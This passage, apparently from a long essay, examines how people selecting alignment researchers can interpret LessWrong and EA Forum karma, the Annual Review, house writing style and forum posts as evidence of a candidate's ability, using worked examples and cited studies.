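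A false accusation of using a language model does the most harm to a newcomer who has no established reputation. If a detector flags a candidate's post, the selector can ask how the candidate wrote it.

### Talking to the author

A live conversation can bring back the difference in effort that Spence's model requires, because someone who pasted in an experiment has to learn it before discussing it. The selector could ask why the author chose the question, where an estimate of 10% came from, or how the author would have done the experiment with a tenth of the data.

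These questions test whether the candidate understands the work, not whether they wrote it. A candidate who can defend every sentence will do well, and deserves to, even if a model wrote them all. However, a candidate could consult a model during a video call, so important conversations are better held in person.

A 15-minute call with everyone who has a post would take a selector about 33 hours for the 130 people in the first invented example and 80 hours for the 320 in the second. Asking for early drafts or the saved versions of a document takes less time. One LessWrong user proposed that the site track how long people spend editing a post. On Freelancer.com, time spent was still informative after ChatGPT, but the applicants had little reason to fake it. If selectors started rewarding it, people could inflate it by leaving the document open.

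Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers who can't rely on the writing will fall back on an author's pedigree and institution. Selectors in alignment could do the same by calling only people they have already heard of, which would hurt the unknown authors who most need their posts to count. A selector with time for 30 calls could reserve ten for strangers chosen at random from those whose posts contain a result she can check.

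## What upvotes measure

A selector with hundreds of posts to read could use other readers' votes to help sort them. LessWrong gives every post a karma score based on those votes, and some of the voters know more about alignment than she does. Whether she should trust the score depends on how the site adds up the votes and what readers were responding to.

### How the site counts a vote

A reader can click once for an ordinary upvote or downvote, or hold the button down for a strong one. The number of points a vote adds or removes depends on the voter's own karma, which is the sum of the scores on everything that person has posted or commented. These figures come from LessWrong's *Vote Strength*:

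| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

So a handful of established users can have as much effect as a crowd of newer ones. Leaving out the author's own vote, a post could reach 30 points in any of these ways:

| Who voted | Number of votes | Score |
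|---|---|---|
| Three users with 25,000 karma, all strong upvotes | 3 | 30 |
| Thirty users with under 1,000 karma, all ordinary upvotes | 30 | 30 |
| Fifteen users with over 1,000 karma, all ordinary upvotes | 15 | 30 |
| Fifteen users with 1,000 karma, ten strong upvotes and five strong downvotes | 15 | 30 |

A selector can see the number of votes by hovering over the score. The vote count distinguishes the first two posts, but the last two still look identical, although readers liked one and argued about the other.

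LessWrong's FAQ says the site weights votes to give people who have earned the community's trust more influence than new users. A commenter on the vote-strength page recalled that the site also wanted to keep an influx of new users from overwhelming its culture. The weighting makes the score more useful to someone selecting researchers if established users are better judges of research, but it also exaggerates any tastes that most of them share.

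The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar system, and *Revisiting the karma system* argued that it lets fairly few people decide which discussions everybody sees. The author's strong vote was worth five points after fewer than a dozen posts. Defenders had replied that vote strength grows more slowly as karma rises. It does on LessWrong, where a user with 500,000 karma has a strong vote less than three times as large as a user with 1,000.

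A candidate's total karma is a worse guide than the score on any one post, because total karma rises with the amount they write. Two hundred comments with 5 points each add up to 1,000, the same total as ten posts with 100 points each.

### Agreement and Alignment Forum karma

In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote to comments, which lets readers record whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they want to see more like it. A comment with high karma and a negative agreement score is good evidence of its author's ability, because people who thought it was wrong still found it worth reading. LessWrong's FAQ describes this feature only for comments. A post's karma combines votes from readers who liked the reasoning with votes from readers who liked the conclusion.

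*Overall karma vs agreement karma* found a strong relationship between the two scores on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers may upvote what they already believe, or good arguments may persuade them, and the totals don't show which. A participant in that discussion noted that one of the forum's most successful posts had three times as many upvotes as agreements, and took this as a sign that its opinion was controversial.

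On LessWrong, Alignment Forum posts have a second score, marked with the Greek letter omega, that only people who can vote on the Alignment Forum affect. For a technical alignment post, this is probably the better score, because the voters are more likely to have understood the post. But the forum admits few members, so the score may reflect very few opinions, and posts that never reached the Alignment Forum don't have one.

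### Why the first hours matter

A post needs readers before it can get votes, and its votes affect how many readers it gets. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the front page ranks recent posts with the formula used by the technology site Hacker News. *How ranking works* (2013) gives that formula as:

ranking score = (votes − 1)<sup>0.8</sup> ÷ (age in hours + 2)<sup>1.8</sup> × penalties

On LessWrong, the ranking formula uses karma in place of votes. Posts fall in the ranking quickly because the exponent on age is much larger than the one on votes. Ignoring penalties, a one-day-old post with 20 points ranks level with a two-day-old post with about 84.

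Early votes also affect a post's ranking far more than late ones. A strong upvote worth 10 points that takes a new post from 2 points to 12 makes its ranking score nearly seven times as large. The same vote on a post with 100 points raises the score by about 8%.

Established authors have an advantage here, because the site automatically gives each new post a strong upvote from its author. A post by an author with 25,000 karma therefore starts at 10 points, and a post by an author with 10 karma starts at 2. If the site applies the formula exactly as the FAQ describes, the first post has almost six times the ranking score of the second before anyone else has read either. Readers can also subscribe to a user and get a notification about each new post, which gives a known author a few early votes that a newcomer won't get.

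Moderators also affect how many people see a post. They classify each new post as a Frontpage post or a Personal blogpost, and readers don't see Personal blogposts in the main list unless they change a setting. Posts about recent events, the community or topics far from the site's main interests are usually classified as Personal blogposts. A selector who finds a candidate's post with 6 points should check how it was classified before concluding that readers didn't like it.

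The moderators choose about three posts a week to curate, which means featuring them on the front page and emailing them to subscribers. In January 2025 the mailing list had over 30,000 subscribers, and typically more than half of them opened the email. A curated post can therefore gain many extra votes because three or four moderators admired it. Their admiration reflects well on the author, but a selector who credits both the curation and the score would be counting it twice.

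The site's recommendation system also brings older posts back to readers. At first, it kept showing each reader the posts that people were most likely to click on. According to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, the team then required half of its recommendations to be more than a year old, with only a fifth under 30 days old. Fewer people clicked, but the developer thought this was better than letting the site drift towards clickbait.

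### Topic, difficulty and date

The clearest figures on how a post's topic affects its karma come from the Effective Altruism Forum. Two members of the team that runs it reported that the ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism community, although such posts received less than a third of the year's karma. They explained that people interested in animal welfare, forecasting or global health may skip posts on each other's subjects, but all of them have opinions about the community. They imagined an author whose post on a problem with randomised trials gets a few appreciative comments, and whose quick post on the forum's font then gets far more karma.

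Alignment research probably has the same problem. Nearly every LessWrong reader can vote on an essay about whether AI companies are reckless, but few can tell whether a new way of training probes works. One voter in LessWrong's yearly vote on its best posts complained that he often couldn't make an informed choice because much of the AI material was so technical. Readers like him tend not to vote on such posts, so a hard post may get a low score even if everyone who voted on it admired it. Long posts probably lose votes too, because people who give up halfway through 9,000 words are unlikely to vote.

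A commenter defended the Effective Altruism Forum's scores against criticism from the Forum's own team. She found high scores useful for identifying posts likely to interest a general reader like her. She thought few high-scoring posts were bad, but many good posts scored low because they were specialised or hardly anyone had seen them. Her view is also a fair guide for selectors, as long as they remember that the scores of community posts and technical posts aren't directly comparable.

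Scores from different years aren't comparable either. LessWrong considered about 1,500 posts for its review of 2018, and authors published 4,826 in 2024, so a new post may have more potential readers but also has more competition. The voting rules have also changed. Before June 2018, every LessWrong user had to vote at full strength. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one vote was worth one point until late 2018. A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* thought that the forum had never re-weighted the old votes, which would explain why many old comments there have scores like 13 points from 13 votes. A selector comparing two candidates' scores should compare each score with those of other posts on the same topic from the same month.

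People also differ in how often they use strong upvotes. One LessWrong user who checked his recent votes estimated that he had strong-upvoted between 5% and 25% of posts, but almost no comments. Another said he used his strong vote less as it grew, because 10 points felt huge on a comment. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* suggested that some people probably strong-upvote everything they or their friends write, while others think this is impolite. LessWrong bans mass voting and voting from second accounts, but a friend with 25,000 karma who likes a candidate's post can still add 10 points to it.

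### Whether votes attract more votes

If readers upvote a post partly because it already has a high score, the total exaggerates how many of them liked it independently. There is some reason to suspect they do. In about 2012, a LessWrong user noticed that the first comment on the site's highest-scoring posts was unusually likely to open with a word like "upvoted". Somebody else then informally tested whether the first comment influences a post's score, and found a medium to large effect. But the scores didn't follow the bell curve that the calculation assumed, so there may have been no effect.

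Some voters pull scores towards the level they think a post deserves. One user explained that he usually looked at how many people had voted before deciding whether to vote. If a joke already had a few upvotes, he left it alone because he didn't want it to end up above more substantial comments. He would also have felt bad if a post with a mixture of good and bad arguments got more than 100 points, and equally bad if it got nothing.

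Either habit means that later votes are not independent opinions. The effect of these habits is hard to separate from that of the front page, where a post with more points stays visible longer and collects more votes even if nobody looks at the number. LessWrong's team could separate the two effects by showing each new post's score to a random half of its readers and comparing how the two halves voted.

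Small gaps in points are very weak evidence for a selector. The difference between 60 and 90 points could come from three strong upvotes in the first hour and the extra day on the front page that followed.

### A second vote a year later

Since 2019 LessWrong has run an Annual Review, in which users vote again on posts after the initial excitement has faded. LessWrong describes it as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Each review covers posts from one calendar year and begins about a year after that year ends, when the posts are one to two years old.

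The review usually has three stages. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and posts with at least two positive votes go forward. For the next month, people write reviews, ideally explaining how they have used a post or what it got wrong. Posts with at least one review then go to a two-week final vote.

Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter could give 50 posts a 4, or 11 posts a 9. In ordinary karma voting, users can strong-upvote as many posts as they like, limited only by their own restraint.

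In *Are we full of bullshit?*, a LessWrong team member who is among the more sceptical about the review explains why he still thinks it's worthwhile. Mathematicians can check proofs and many physicists can repeat experiments, but most arguments on LessWrong can't be tested so easily, so the community needs some way to revisit the posts that excited it and see whether they still make sense.

*Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, published in February 2026, reports that users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024. Of the nominated posts, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total. The site chose 50 of these, about 1% of all 2024 posts, to display as the best of the year. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

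### Does the review agree with karma?

After the first review, which covered 2018, a user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between posts' karma and their totals in the final vote, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Leaving out *Affordance Widths*, which voters had heavily marked down because of who wrote it, raised the figure to 0.425. If both scores followed bell curves, a correlation in this range would mean that the post with more karma also did better in the review in about 62 to 64 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

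Another user thought the chart showed karma following the review fairly well up to about 150 points, but not above that. He took this as weak evidence that very popular posts had attracted votes simply by being popular. Someone else thought the relationship looked good at all karma levels, except for three outliers.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, saw "little correlation" between karma and the review's results in both of its first two years, though the 2018 correlation is closer to moderate. He was pleased, because a review that merely reproduced the karma ranking would have been a waste of effort. In Arnold and Habryka's *2019 Review* (2021), he wrote that he trusted the results far more than a list of posts sorted by karma.

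The 2018 figure may also make karma look worse than it is. It covers only about 75 posts that had already been nominated, and nominators are more likely to remember posts that many people read. If most posts with very low karma never reach the final vote, the calculation leaves out the comparisons where karma would be most accurate. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* has a similar limitation, because it compared karma with estimates of the research value of ten posts that had all won the forum's prize.

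But the review isn't an independent check. Its voters use the same site and have probably seen the original scores, and the site multiplies each review vote by the voter's strong-vote power, which grows with karma. In the 2019 review, 88 people voted on 116 posts. Three of the top 15 were by Raymond Arnold, a member of the team that ran the review, and three were by Scott Alexander, one of the site's best-known writers. Those posts may have deserved their places, but the result can't show whether voters would have ranked them as highly under unfamiliar names.

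In *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, one person discussing the 2018 results worried that the vote had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness. His example was *Affordance Widths*, which scored −140. He thought its model was basically true, though he wouldn't have put it in the top 35, and he doubted that voters who didn't know the author would have scored it so low. A single voter can also noticeably lower a post's score, as when one person used 465 of 500 points to cast a vote of −30 against *Realism about Rationality*.

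The review is also better at finding good posts than at exposing bad ones. A critic of the 2024 process proposed a contest for posts that had many upvotes but turned out to be false or confused. Someone replied that users could find these posts by comparing the highest-scoring posts with the review results. But a post can do badly in the review because nobody remembered it. Critics also have a reason to keep quiet, because a critical review of an otherwise unreviewed post helps it into the final vote.

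Even two years can be too short a time to judge a post. Alex Turner rewrote his post about power-seeking for the 2019 review, and more than two years later he withdrew his view of why its proofs mattered.

The main problem for a newcomer is that review results come too late. A post from March 2026 would get its result in early 2028 if the timetable stays the same, long after its author had applied for jobs. John Wentworth's *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* came fifth in the 2019 review among voters with at least 1,000 karma, but the results appeared more than a year after the Long-Term Future Fund decided to give him a grant. The LessWrong team has been letting users bet on which posts will do well in the review, and their bets could eventually give selectors an earlier estimate.

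A selector can still use the review when a candidate has been writing for a few years. The written reviews are more helpful than the rankings because they may describe how somebody used the post. Authors sometimes review their own work. If a candidate has reviewed a two-year-old post and explained which part didn't hold up, that is better evidence of research judgment than a place in the top 50.

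### A hundred points and twenty points

In the 2026 discussion of LessWrong's rules on AI text, Raymond Arnold, a moderator of the site, used karma as a rough test of whom to trust to write with a language model. He said he would trust people who had written several posts with more than 100 points, or who obviously could. He thought most other users would be making a mistake if they gave a model a large part in their writing.

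In the same comment, he said he had seen posts of clearly poor AI-generated text reach about 20 points. He thought users could handle such writing when they paid attention, but often didn't pay attention. A user had recently offered an AI-written comment as an example of a decent one, but agreed, after a few others objected, that it was less meaningful than it had seemed.

The two remarks are compatible. Two strong upvotes from users with 25,000 karma are enough to give a post 20 points, as are twenty ordinary upvotes from people who only skimmed it. For someone to get several undeserved scores above 100, many more people, or many more established users, would have to overrate their posts on separate occasions. Arnold also said "obviously could write", so he didn't treat the lack of such a record as proof that someone was untrustworthy.

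His test, however, was meant to identify people who could use a language model without publishing nonsense, which requires care and a good sense of what readers will find worthwhile. A selector hiring someone to design experiments needs to know other things as well. It is also much easier to get more than 100 karma with an essay on the future of AI than with a careful negative result about probes.

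### How a selector can use the score

A score above 100 is reasonable evidence that a post is readable and interests a lot of people. If the post makes a technical claim, knowledgeable readers have probably had a chance to object, so the selector should look for their comments. The score is stronger evidence if the candidate has several such posts on different subjects, or if the omega score is also high. It is weaker evidence if the post was about a controversy or the author was already well known. A selector who needs someone to explain research to the public can give the score more weight than one who needs an experimenter.

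A score between about 20 and 100 upvotes should, on its own, hardly change an evaluator's opinion of the author. A good technical post, a pleasant summary and a weak essay with two influential admirers can all score in this range. These limits are rough because the usual score differs between topics and years.

A low score is ambiguous, but the number of votes helps in interpreting it. A selector can learn little from four points on three votes, because hardly anyone voted. If the four points came from 25 votes, many readers disliked the post or disagreed with each other about it. According to LessWrong's FAQ, newcomers who are quickly downvoted have probably broken one of the site's norms or missed something regular users expect them to know. The comments usually make clear whether the argument was bad or the author was only unfamiliar with the site.

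A selector can use a post's score more sensibly if she reads the post first. If she sees 140 points before reading, she may read a vague paragraph generously, and if she sees 3, she may stop at the first awkward sentence. To avoid this, a colleague can copy the post into a document without the author's name, date, score or comments. The selector reads it and writes down what she thinks of the question, the evidence and the main weakness before opening the original page.

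If a reviewer's opinion of a post differs a lot from its score, she should look for the reason instead of splitting the difference. If a commenter found a mistake that she missed, she should change her mind because of the mistake. If she finds no such comment, and the post is on an unfashionable topic and has five votes, she can keep her opinion.

An Effective Altruism Forum user has suggested hiding the score of each new post until it reaches 20 or falls to −20. This would make early votes more independent, though a post with a hidden score could still rise up the front page.

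Hiding a post's score doesn't change how the selector found it. If she found it on the front page or in the curated email, voters and moderators had already chosen it. When she is looking for candidates who haven't applied, she can sort LessWrong's archive by date instead of score, pick a week, and read a few alignment posts with fewer than 20 points.

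## Writing in the community's style

Established LessWrong users' votes count the most, and many of these users write in a similar style. A selector who has read the site for years will recognise it within a few lines. Some of that style comes from careful habits of thought, but a newcomer can pick up the phrases without learning to think that way.

### What the style looks like

Regulars like to put numbers on their beliefs. LessWrong's guide for new users cites Yudkowsky's estimate that the Sequences, the long series of posts the site grew out of, were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that readers could find elsewhere with some hard searching, and 15% original ideas. Raymond Arnold thought his warning about writing with a language model applied to ">75%" of users.

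An author who writes a number may have asked herself how often she would be wrong, which is a good habit, or she may have typed 80% because it sounds careful. If she is right only 60% of the time when she says 80%, she will still get eight or more of ten separate predictions right about one time in six, so a selector can't detect her overconfidence from three percentages in one post. A selector learns more by asking what the number is a percentage of. "80% that the probe fails on the larger model" has a clear answer, but nobody could check Yudkowsky's 15% without first agreeing on what counts as one idea.

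Authors also state their confidence in words. Many posts open with an "epistemic status", a line about how sure the author is and how much work went into the post. Within a post, a moderator will describe a rule as "fairly likely" to become a guideline, where an official elsewhere would simply announce it. Such phrases are informative only if they vary with the author's confidence. An author who writes "I think" before both her main result and the date of a conference is just following the community's style.

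Writers in the community also list their doubts. The moderator who drafted the notice for first-time authors said he was "particularly unsure" how to treat people who lacked background knowledge, and asked for comments. His doubt was about a specific decision, and he had published the draft partly so that readers could help with it. Readers can't help with a general disclaimer such as "I may be wrong about all of this", because it doesn't identify a specific doubt.

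Writing in the community's style also means using its terms. In the 2019 discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, Morgan Sinclaire doubted that success in other technical research proved much about alignment research, because in this field "the tails come apart". Regulars use the phrase when two abilities go together in general but the very best people at one are seldom the very best at the other. The idea is useful for thinking about selection, and someone who uses the phrase correctly has probably understood it. But the phrase is also easy to repeat, and using it doesn't show that the pattern holds in the case at hand.

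References to well-known posts work in a similar way. The guide warns newcomers that people on the site will expect them to know concepts such as Conservation of Expected Evidence and Making Beliefs Pay Rent, both titles of posts by Yudkowsky. A good reference shows that the author found out what others had argued and is answering it, not only that she knows which post people usually link. A selector can tell the difference by covering up the link and checking whether the paragraph still contains an argument.

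### What the moderators turn away

In 2026 a LessWrong moderator explained that the site tells newcomers a first post is "kind of like a job application" and holds them to a higher standard than established users. The comparison is useful to selectors because it raises the question of which qualities the moderators are screening for.

In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the moderators published the standard reasons they give to rejected authors:

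- The post is poor or elementary writing about AI, with no new point, evidence or good reasoning.
- It ignores earlier discussion that most readers of the site know, or attacks a position without showing who holds it.
- It lacks "rationality basics", such as making predictions, defining terms clearly and putting numbers on uncertainty.
- The introduction doesn't make the main point obvious.
- The reasoning is muddled, for instance because the author misunderstands how language models work.
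- The author has copied it from another blog without adapting it to the site.
- It is gratuitously offensive.

Most of these would be good reasons to reject writing anywhere. A journal editor would also reject a paper that ignored earlier work or got basic facts wrong. But the second, third and sixth reasons depend partly on knowing LessWrong. A philosopher who answers every serious objection in her own field's literature may still miss an objection that LessWrong regulars consider decisive. A statistician who gives a confidence interval has stated his uncertainty, but a busy moderator may be looking for a phrase like "I'd say 70%".

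Framing can affect whether LessWrong accepts a post. For copied posts, the moderators suggest either rewriting the post in a style aimed more at truth than at persuasion, or adding an introduction that explains why people on LessWrong might find it interesting. The second option leaves the argument unchanged, so the moderators could accept the same reasoning they had previously rejected.

The moderators don't have long to decide on each submission. One of them, working through several days of submissions, wanted to learn within about three sentences who a post was for and what it claimed. They often disagree, and they have argued about fiction. One moderator wanted authors to show some ability with plainer posts first, because he couldn't judge a story from its first few paragraphs.

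The filter probably doesn't turn away many brilliant researchers over their style. A reader who looked through the rejected posts found a post by somebody who heard voices at night, a video with an open message to Yudkowsky, and long, mediocre stories about AI. He came away with more respect for the moderators. He was also baffled by an article in Chinese on an English-language site, but he didn't discuss its content, so its quality is unknown. The moderators told newcomers that the bar might be lower than they think.

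### Whether sounding like a regular helps

Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, measured whether people respond better to writing that resembles a community's own. They studied eight Reddit forums, including ones for science questions, fitness and politics. Reddit users vote on what others write, and the net result is called karma.

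To separate style from subject, researchers kept 854 common words and replaced all the others with their part of speech, so that "my telescope cracked" would become something like "my [noun] [verb]". They trained a simple model on the patterns in each forum. Given a thread (a post with all its comments) not used in training, the model picked the right forum 86.5% of the time, compared with 11% by chance and about 70% for models that used only the topics. Even forums about similar subjects differed in style.

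In all eight forums, threads written more like the rest of the forum tended to have more karma. The correlations ran from 0.13 for fitness to 0.53 for politics. If both measures followed bell curves, the thread closer to the forum's style would have more karma in about 54 of every 100 pairs on the fitness forum and 69 on the politics forum. Matching the forum's usual topics didn't help, and its correlation with karma was negative in most cases.

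Change My View, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, is probably the most similar of the eight forums to LessWrong. LessWrong's guide mentions it as a place with similar aims. The correlation for Change My View was 0.17, among the weaker ones. Perhaps people who come for arguments care less about whether a post matches the community's style, although one forum is too little evidence for that.

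These figures don't show that an author gains karma by imitating a forum. Tran and Ostendorf used only threads with at least 100 comments, and they measured the language of everyone in the thread together. A popular thread may attract regulars who make it sound more like the forum, so the karma could come before the style. They also found that individual users who matched a forum's style tended to have more well-received comments there, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.45. But frequent commenting could explain both, since it gives people more practice and more chances to do well.

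*The Language of Approval* (2025) comes closer to separating cause from effect. It studied posts in 100 Reddit forums, using statistical methods meant to hold other influences constant, and found that an author's wording affects how people receive a post. It also found a persistent gap between what the forums' written rules recommend and what works in practice. If LessWrong is similar, a newcomer who follows the guide exactly could still sound wrong to regulars, who learned the style by reading each other. However, the study did not experiment with changing the wording of real posts, and its conclusion recommends field experiments as a next step.

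### How newcomers pick it up, and when they stop

In a 2013 study, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tracked the language of two beer review websites. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of such research, they modelled each community's language month by month to compare each reviewer's writing with the language of the time. New members first moved towards the community's way of writing, then stopped adapting while its language kept changing. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, puts the turning point about a third of the way through a person's time on the site, whether that lasted one year or ten.

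They could also use a newcomer's early language to help predict how long she would stay. This suggests that a post in fluent house style may show that its author has settled into the community and likes it. That is useful to a selector if the author will have to work with people from the site, but it is little evidence of whether she can design an experiment.

The second stage affects selectors as well. Grant-makers and mentors have often been in the community for a long time, and if forum users resemble beer reviewers, many of them stopped picking up new expressions years ago. A selector who learned to write on LessWrong in 2012 may feel more at home with a candidate who cites the old posts than with one who uses the vocabulary of 2026, even though both candidates have adapted equally to the community.

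Outsiders find it harder to match the language of some forums than others. *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape* (2017) compared how closely regular and occasional users matched a Reddit forum's language. Occasional users matched it at least as closely as regular users on a general question-and-answer forum, but much less closely on a cooking forum, which had a stable vocabulary of its own. LessWrong is probably more like the cooking forum, since it has used some of its terms since 2009 and most of its terms would puzzle an outsider.

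Nobody seems to have measured any of this on LessWrong itself. The closest work compares its sister site, the Alignment Forum, with arXiv. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) found that theoretical work tended to go to the Alignment Forum and applied work to arXiv. The comparison used titles with abstracts or opening paragraphs, so it mainly captures subject rather than style. It also predates the surge of new writers and arXiv's change of rules. Still, a selector who finds forum posts more appealing than arXiv papers may be responding to their subject as well as their style, and she would have to compare posts and papers on the same question to separate the two.

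### What shared terms are good for

LessWrong's guide defends its vocabulary by pointing out that people at a mathematics conference assume everyone knows calculus. This is a fair comparison for terms that stand for a definite result. Conservation of Expected Evidence is one. It states that if finding something would make you more confident in a belief, then failing to find it must make you less confident, and that the two possibilities have to average out to what you believe now:

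P(strong) = P(strong, given a good post) × P(good post) + P(strong, given no good post) × P(no good post)

In the earlier invented example, 13% of candidates had a good post, so the average chance that a candidate is strong, after checking for a post, is 31% × 13% + 7% × 87%. That is about 10%, the share of strong candidates the selector started with. She therefore can't count a good post in someone's favour and treat the lack of one as irrelevant. An author who writes "conservation of expected evidence" doesn't have to explain this, and a reader who knows the term can quickly tell whether she has used it correctly.

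Stating uncertainty as a number can be defended in a similar way, because it helps make a claim definite enough to be wrong. If a candidate gives her method a 70% chance of working on a model twice the size, a reader can run the test or offer her a bet. Even if nobody does, the selector can ask her in an interview why she chose 70% and not 40%.

The style may also be evidence of effort. A moderator's draft notice for rejected authors put the site's core readings at over half a million words, which is more than 33 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Someone who has done the reading is serious about joining the conversation. But it takes strong and weak researchers with free evenings about the same effort, so as a signal in Spence's sense it separates people by keenness rather than ability. A newcomer can also skip the reading and learn twenty terms from a glossary, or ask a language model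 to add them.

### Whom a familiar style leaves out

People who hire often like applicants who remind them of themselves, and this can happen without anybody meaning to be unfair. A selector who often reads and writes on LessWrong can follow a candidate's reasoning faster when it is written in the style she uses herself. Familiar terms may also make her feel that she and the author understand each other, so she accepts a step in the argument that she should have checked. Kulveit suspected something like this in 2019, when he expected Habryka to favour people who like using LessWrong.

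An invented example illustrates the harm this could do. Suppose 500 forum regulars and 500 outsiders apply for a programme, and 10% of each group are strong. Eighty percent of the regulars write in house style, whether they are strong or weak, and so do 10% of the outsiders.

| | Regulars | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Strong applicants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
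| Write in house style | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Strong and write in house style | 40 | 5 | 45 |

A selector who reads only the 450 applications in house style finds 45 strong people, or one in ten, the same rate as choosing at random. She also misses 45 of the 50 strong outsiders. It will look to her as though strong candidates mostly come from the forum, because nearly all the ones she finds do. If regulars were stronger on average, the style would be some evidence of ability, but she could get most of that evidence by checking whether candidates know the earlier arguments.

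The outsiders in such a pool would include people with the skills the field says it needs. An experimenter trained in machine learning expresses uncertainty by reporting an average over five training runs with an error bar. A philosopher numbers her premises and spends six pages on the best objection to the third. Both do what the community's style is supposed to encourage. Yudkowsky estimated that 85% of the Sequences was standard or available elsewhere, so a well-trained person may know most of the ideas under other names.

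For researchers who write in Polish or Portuguese, the community's style is a second hurdle after English. Translated word for word, "the tails come apart" reads as a sentence about animals instead of statistical distributions. Someone who thinks about alignment in Polish has to learn both the English term and what the community means by it, and the best discussions of that meaning are on the site she is trying to join.

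Outsiders may also find it hard to learn what they did wrong. One newcomer who had run into trouble on LessWrong wondered how many others the site had rejected in the same way. This person had posted mainly to get feedback, accepted that the idea might be crazy, and asked only for an explanation at a level they could follow. The idea may well have been bad, but neither its author nor a selector who stops reading at the second paragraph can easily tell a bad idea from a good one that isn't written in the community's style.

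### Putting a post into another field's words

A selector can test how much of a post's appeal comes from its style by restating the argument in the vocabulary of another field. LessWrong's moderators list a small version of this, "tabooing" a word, among the basics they expect of newcomers. It means explaining what you mean without using that word.

The test works on single terms as well as whole posts, and forum users have sometimes applied it to each other's language. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter challenged two terms taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. He suggested that "Murphyjitsu" was just a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and asks why. One of the fund's managers agreed, and said the workshop had changed the name because participants didn't take to the old one. The commenter also thought that "double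 crux" only meant finding the premise two people disagree about. The manager disputed this, and the centre's definition supports him, because it also requires both people to be ready to change their minds if they turn out to be wrong about that premise.

| Forum wording | In other words | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of Expected Evidence | The law of total probability, applied to beliefs | Everything, and a statistician can check it |
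| Murphyjitsu | A pre-mortem | Everything except the name |
| Double crux | A disputed premise that would change both people's minds | A narrower idea than "the premise we disagree on" |
| "The tails come apart" | The best in one field are seldom the very best in a related one | A claim about alignment research that now needs evidence |
| "Molochpilled" | Unclear | Little, by its author's own account |

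In the last example, a reader commenting on LessWrong's guide objected that the introduction felt "molochpilled", after Moloch, the regulars' name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. When someone asked for clarification, the reader admitted to not being sure how to explain, then tried to describe how friends might react to the text. The reader had a real worry, that the wording made the site sound as if it wanted to win conflicts, and saying so plainly was more useful than the term.

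To test a whole post, the selector could ask a colleague who doesn't read the forums to explain its main argument to people in the colleague's own field, without forum terms or links. Suppose a candidate's post argues that a model trained to be honest in easy cases will be dishonest in hard ones. An economist might restate it as a problem of paying workers by an imperfect measure of what the employer wants. If the economist can say which assumption the argument depends on and how someone might dispute it, the post contains an argument. If the economist can only say that incentives matter, the post probably relied on its readers already agreeing with it.

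A failed restatement doesn't always count against the author. The colleague may not know enough to follow the argument, and some conceptual work introduces a term for something that other fields can't yet describe. *Embedded Agency* would be longer and clumsier in the language of economics, because economists' models usually assume the separation between agent and world that Garrabrant and Demski were questioning. The selector should look at where the restatement broke down. If the colleague needed two pages to replace one term, the term expressed a lot. The colleague may also fix a gap in the argument without saying so, so the author should say whether the restatement matches what she meant.

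The test can also run in reverse, with a forum regular rewriting an outsider's proposal in house style while keeping the same claims and evidence. Different selectors could score each version without knowing about the other. If the rewrite scored higher, the reason would be either that selectors favoured the familiar style or that the regular had explained the idea better to that audience. Detecting an effect as small as the one editors produced in the economics experiment would take about 400 separate ratings of each version, which is more than one fund could manage. A programme with several dozen mentors could still find out whether the effect was large.

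## Why posts favour conceptual over empirical candidates

An economist can restate a conceptual post and point to its weakest assumption because the whole argument is on the page. If she read a post about an experiment, she might explain the result perfectly and still have no idea whether the author's code worked. This gives conceptual candidates an advantage with selectors who rely on posts. A conceptual candidate's post is close to a sample of the work the job requires, while an empirical candidate's post mostly reports work the reader can't see, so it is closer to a sign of ability.

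### What the reader can see

*Embedded Agency* is itself the work Garrabrant and Demski produced, so if they had skipped a step, a careful reader could find the gap. Karvonen's main products were a trained model, a set of probes and the code that connected them, and his post only described these. When his code wrongly counted unfinished games as draws, a reader of the post could see only a chart with many draws.

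An empirical post still shows some of its author's judgment. Readers can see Karvonen's choice of question and his comparison with an untrained model, but his skill at carrying out the work is harder to judge. Neel Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly a beginner gets feedback on them. Writing and debugging code for an experiment gives feedback within minutes or hours, choosing the next experiment within weeks, and coming up with good research ideas within months. A selector can learn something about the slower skills from a post, but almost nothing about debugging, which may take up most of an experimenter's day.

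Conceptual posts also leave out work, since a definition that looks obvious may have replaced several worse ones. A selector can judge the definition without seeing those, but to judge a chart she needs to know what the code did.

### What each kind of post costs to write and to check

For a conceptual researcher, writing the post is a large part of doing the research. An experimenter has usually finished the research by the time she starts to write, so the post is an extra task that she may skip if she already has a job or a supervisor who knows her work.

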